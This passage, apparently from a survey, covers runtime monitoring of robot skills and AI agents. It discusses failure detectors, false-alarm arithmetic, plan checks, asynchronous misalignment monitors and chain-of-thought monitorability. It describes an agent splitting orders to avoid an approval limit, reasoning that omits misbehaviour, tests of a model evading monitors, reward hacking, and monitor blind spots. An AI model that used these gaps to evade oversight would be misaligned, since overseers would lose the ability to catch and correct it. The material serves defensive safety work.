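A safety margin helps if the errors are small. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, an estimated advantage of more than 2ε guarantees that interrupting is better. But an agent that waits for this margin may keep running an option that is up to 4ε worse than the alternative, which is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 when ε = 0.1. The margin doesn't help in the example, where one estimate is wrong by 0.9, and engineers rarely know ε in a situation the agent has never encountered.

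A monitor can compare a skill's expected course with its observed one without value estimates. If "cross the ward" always took 10 or 20 steps in training, a robot still crossing at step 21 is doing something new, and a step counter can raise an alarm. This comparison catches only departures from what happened in training, so, like the surprise penalty in Safe Option-Critic, it won't catch a robot that scrapes a bed rail on every run.

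Stopping also has to be safe. A robot that freezes in a doorway can block an emergency trolley, and an arm that lets go halfway through a lift drops its load. A robot therefore needs another behavior to switch to when its policy is interrupted, such as the learned recovery skills of Vats and colleagues.

### Failure detectors for robot skills

The detector in *SAFE* (2025) reads the internal features of a vision-language-action model and estimates whether the current run will fail. Its training data are runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. The method relies on the finding that features from failing runs tend to fall in the same region even when the tasks differ. One version adds up a score over time:

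s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here e₁ to e_t are the features at each step, g is a small network, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The detector raises an alarm when s_t passes a threshold that changes over the run.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold. It uses the scores from a set of successful runs to compute a band that a new successful run's scores will stay inside from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.05, at most 5% of successful runs should cause a false alarm.

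In simulation, this version scored a failed run higher than a successful one 81% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the best method outside SAFE achieved 74% on the new tasks. These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure whether the detector recognises a failure early enough to prevent it. A detector that reacts only once a broken vial is on the floor can still rank the run correctly.

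Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes before or as the failure starts. They train their detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed run before the failure starts, so it can't rely on signs of damage already done. The table shows the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Alarms unrelated to failure would score at most 20%. The SAFE column shows whichever version of SAFE did better.

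| What was new in the test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 42.3% |
| Combinations of familiar parts | 67.0% | 47.0% | 46.2% |
| A whole skill | 67.8% | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| A task on a real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

VLA-TuG clearly outperforms the other detector only when the whole skill is new. On new real-robot tasks, both detectors are only slightly better than random alarms. The failure times are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them from video.

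VLA-TuG is fast enough to use while the policy runs, adding 0.12 milliseconds to a policy call that takes 54 milliseconds. In one simulated demonstration, it raised an alarm before the robot put a bowl in the wrong compartment, and the robot succeeded after a correction. This suggests that the features can reveal a wrong target as well as a clumsy grip, though Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often such corrections work.

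### Guarantees on new tasks

The false-alarm guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration runs and new runs together would make no statistical difference. A new task breaks this condition, but *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that successful runs scored similarly on familiar and new tasks, and suggests that thresholds transfer well in practice.

The tests by Podolinsky and colleagues are less reassuring. They ran 14 trials, each with some tasks held out as new, and calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks. With two standard calibration methods, the false-alarm rate on new tasks stayed within its target in at most 21% of trials. Their own method calibrates false alarms and missed failures together. In 4 to 7 of the 14 trials, depending on the target, the data couldn't support both guarantees and the method produced no threshold, which is more useful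 to a hospital than a threshold that doesn't work. In the remaining trials, the false-alarm target held 40% to 86% of the time.

Changes in the scene and in the wording of instructions also cause problems. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with clutter and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data, then tested it on real robots using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

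| Detector | Robot running π0 | Robot running π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE with the added runs | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The added runs improved the detector's scores for both robots, but for π0 it still scored below a rule that flags every run as a failure. That rule is impractical because the robot would never finish a task. The detector's scores are averages over nine alarm settings, and one well-chosen setting might do better.

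The detector in *FailureSpot* (2026) scores each moment of a run separately to locate where the failure begins. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm when either of two checks does, so it catches failures that one check misses. Combining checks this way also raises the false alarm rate. Two independent checks with a 5% false alarm rate each would have a combined rate of 9.75%.

### How many alarms are real?

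A low false-alarm rate for one skill can become a high one for a whole task. Suppose a task makes 50 skill calls and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

so a nurse would have to check on about two tasks in five even if nothing ever went wrong.

Most alarms are also false when failures are rare. By Bayes' rule, which Podolinsky and colleagues apply to their detector,

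share of alarms that are real = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Here π is the share of calls that fail, TPR is the share of failures the monitor catches, and FPR is the share of good calls that trigger a false alarm. Suppose π is 0.1%, TPR is 95%, and FPR is 1%. In 100,000 calls, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 failures and raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 good calls. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real.

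Podolinsky and colleagues report that at least 58% to 71% of alarms were real, a much better figure. Their false-alarm targets ranged from 10% to 50%, and at those rates the formula can give 58% only if more than a tenth of all runs fail, which is too many for a robot making deliveries. With one failure per 1,000 calls and a 10% false-alarm rate, about 1% of alarms would be real, and nearly every 50-call task would include a false alarm.

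Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms real. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 3,000 successful calls in a row without an alarm. Adding a second check may be easier. If it confirms 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 90% of the confirmed alarms are real. But this assumes the two checks make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both depend on the same camera.

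The robot's response can also depend on how strong the evidence is. After a weak alarm, it could slow down and look again, and call a nurse only if the sign persists. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but the robot might do too little if only a brief warning precedes a sudden failure.

### Checking a plan before it starts

*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) checks a robot's plan by predicting its results. GPT-4o proposes three plans. A second network, the world model, predicts image features of the scene after each step. A critic then scores whether successive predictions fit together and whether the last one satisfies the goal. If no plan passes, GPT-4o tries again.

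They tested the system on a small robot arm that moves coloured blocks, with ten episodes of each of six tasks.

| Result | GPT-4o's first plan | Verify2Act |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| Wrong plan | 6.7% | 0% |
| Right plan, failed execution | 43.3% | 16.7% |

The left column adds up to 103%, so at least one of its entries is wrong. The rise in success is large, but better plans can explain only a small part of it. GPT-4o's first plan was already right in 56 of 60 episodes, and the drop from four wrong plans to none could be chance. Most of the gain came from fewer failed grasps and placements, although both systems used the same low-level skills. The chosen plans may have been easier to carry out, or the robot may have failed less often by chance.

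A separate test gives better evidence for the checker. In 42 real scenes, the checker ranked a correct plan first 97.6% of the time with a step that matched the camera image to its simulated training data, and 71.4% without it. Choosing at random would succeed about 6% of the time.

Two design choices limit how much the check can improve safety. The simulated training data show each block before and after a move but not the arm, so the world model has no basis for predicting that the arm will knock something over during the move. And if no plan passes after two rounds of replanning, the robot carries out the best unverified one. That suits an experiment with blocks, but a hospital would want the robot to stop and ask. Checking also increases the time per planning call from 3.4 seconds to 24.

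The feasibility evaluators of Zhao and colleagues belong at this stage too, since they reject subgoals before the robot pursues them.

### Checking a plan as it unfolds

A language-model agent can plan one action at a time, which is slow and expensive, or several at once, which leaves the later actions out of date if an early one fails. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. The agent writes up to five actions together, with a short expectation for each, such as "You move the glass cup to the oven." After each action, a verifier compares the expectation with what happened. If they don't match, the agent discards the remaining actions and plans again.

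In one run, the oven was closed and the cup stayed where it was. An agent without the check then switched on the empty oven and waited, while the agent with the check stopped after the failed move. The table gives average scores out of 100 and token use relative to planning each action separately.

| Benchmark | One action at a time | Several, unchecked | Several, checked | Cost when checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
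| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 65% |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks in text) | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 69% |
| EB-Habitat (household tasks in images) | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 71% |

The checks recovered nearly all of the lost performance and still saved 29% to 35% of the tokens. They work best on text. On a sample of 300 image cases, the verifier was right in 202 of the 232 where the action had changed nothing, but in only 44 of the 68 where the action had changed something and the verifier had to judge whether the change was expected. Dangerous results are more likely to be in the second group, since an action that changes nothing usually does little harm.

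About 60% of actions also had no check. The agent sets no expectations for actions that gather information, such as opening a drawer, because it can't predict what it will find.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't show the strategy is right, and that the check comes too late to undo the action. The planner also writes the expectations. If it sends the robot to the wrong ward, it will write that the robot should arrive there, and the observation will match. SEAL, the action filter of Wu and colleagues, has the same weakness.

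### Watching a whole sequence

Some failures appear only across several steps. Suppose the hospital requires a pharmacist's approval for any order above £10,000, and the ordering agent places three orders of £9,000 in one afternoon. Each order passes a check that looks at one action at a time. Only a monitor that sees all three orders can detect that the agent spent £27,000 without approval.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation if it finds a possible problem, such as a destructive change that the user didn't ask for. The review is asynchronous, so the agent keeps working in the meantime. OpenAI warns that "an action may already have completed before monitoring identifies a concern", and that stopping the agent does not undo earlier actions. If a review takes 30 seconds and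 the agent acts every five seconds, six more actions can go through. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

The system also has to identify which requests belong together. According to OpenAI, it can stop a conversation automatically only if the developer uses a method that preserves context between requests. Otherwise, it still reviews the requests and can send alerts, but it doesn't stop the agent. One older interface has no coverage. Linking requests may still not be enough when the problem is spread over many agents, as it was in the incident at OpenAI that METR investigated.

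### Full logs or summaries

Rereading an agent's full history after every step takes a lot of compute. If the agent takes 200 steps of 500 tokens each, a monitor that does this processes about 10 million tokens in total. A monitor that reads only a 1,000-token summary and the newest step each time processes 300,000. Long logs can also make a monitor less accurate, as they did for GPT-4o in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

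But a summary can hide a failure from the monitor, just as a report can hide it from the high level. In the hospital example, "Three orders placed, £9,000 each" preserves the evidence, and "cupboards restocked" removes it. A summary might still help if it keeps the relevant evidence and the full log is too long for the monitor to read well. It could never help an ideal monitor, which could write the same summary from the full log.

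If the worker writes the summary, the monitor depends on the same report as the orchestrator, and any omission affects both. Software can instead copy amounts, recipients, permissions and failed attempts directly from the log, and let the monitor open the full record when something looks odd. The summary will still leave out whatever the designer didn't think to copy.

### Reading the model's reasoning

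Many language models write out a chain of thought before they act. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may detect a bad intention or misunderstanding before any action reveals it. In a hierarchy, a worker's chain of thought can also show how it reached its result, which its final message usually omits.

This source of information has become less reliable in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, explains that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Another passage, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths.

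OpenAI says its evidence that the model could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to do so, and that it has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks.

That last comparison is hard to interpret because monitorability also fell. As a hypothetical example, if the flags depended on the chain of thought, and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve with no change in behaviour. A drop in flags is good evidence of improvement only if the monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour has stayed about the same. OpenAI cites other evaluations in Astra's favour, but it also concludes that developers need ways to audit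 alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

Another problem with robots is that their written reasoning may not control their movements at all. In the gibberish test on DeepThinkVLA, monitoring the text would have given little information about what the arm would do.

### Reading the network's activations

SAFE and VLA-TuG show that activations, the numbers inside a running network, can carry signs of an approaching failure. In principle they could also reveal which subgoal a skill is pursuing. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier such as

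Pr(goal is the desk) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the vector of activations and training sets the weights w and b. If the probe gave a high probability of "desk" while the order was "find the nurse", the monitor could stop the robot before it left the medicine.

The probe, like the skill, can't learn to distinguish the two goals unless its training data include runs with the nurse away from the desk. If engineers have many such runs, they can retrain the skill and fix the fault itself. A probe is more attractive when they have only a few or can't change the skill. They would also have to alter the activations and see whether the robot changes course, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

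Evidence on detecting reward hacking while the policy runs is limited. In *The Horcrux*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) built a small language model with a planner, a coordinator and executors as separate modules. Their rule labels a layer as reward hacking if both its average activation and a detection score exceed set thresholds. They report 34% less reward hacking when the model divides a task into 12 to 25 steps.

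The evidence for that figure is weak. The test set had only 50 samples. The paper defines the risk of reward hacking as 1 minus a consistency score, and that score was 0.164 for every sample, so the measure doesn't distinguish riskier samples from safer ones. Sahoo and Junkin acknowledge that their result is a correlation and may not hold for larger models.

Their design also makes the boundaries between levels explicit. A single network can develop skills during training without any call or report to mark where each one starts and ends. Researchers then can't add an outcome check until they have located the skill inside the network, and they could be wrong about where it begins and ends.

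### Which check for which failure?

The table matches the main types of failure with a suitable check and its blind spot.

| Failure | Check | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| An action breaks a known safety rule | Shield | Hazards missing from the rules, and harm beyond the steps it predicts |
| A skill is incompetent in a new situation | Failure detector on the skill's internal features | New tasks, where many alarms are late or false |
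| A skill competently pursues the wrong goal | Outcome check that the skill doesn't control, such as a badge scan | Harm before the outcome, and wrong orders |
| A skill passes its subtask's test without doing the subtask | Second measurement, separate from the one that sets the reward | Anything that fools both measurements |
| The high level sets an unreachable subgoal | Feasibility evaluator beforehand, time limit during the run | Subgoals unlike its training data, and damage before time runs out |
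| One skill leaves the next in a bad starting state | Check of the entry conditions in the skill's contract | Details that the entry conditions leave out |
| The plan won't achieve the goal | Prediction of the plan's results | Harm on the way, and errors in the world model |
| An early action fails and the rest of the plan is out of date | Comparison of expected and observed results | Irreversible actions, and expectations that share the plan's error |
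| The actions ignore the plan | Comparison of each predicted outcome with the written step | Wrong plans that the robot follows correctly |
| Harm builds up over many steps or agents | Monitor that reads the whole sequence | Actions completed before the review, and details missing from a summary |
| A language model misbehaves knowingly | Monitor that reads the chain of thought | Reasoning that leaves the misbehaviour out |
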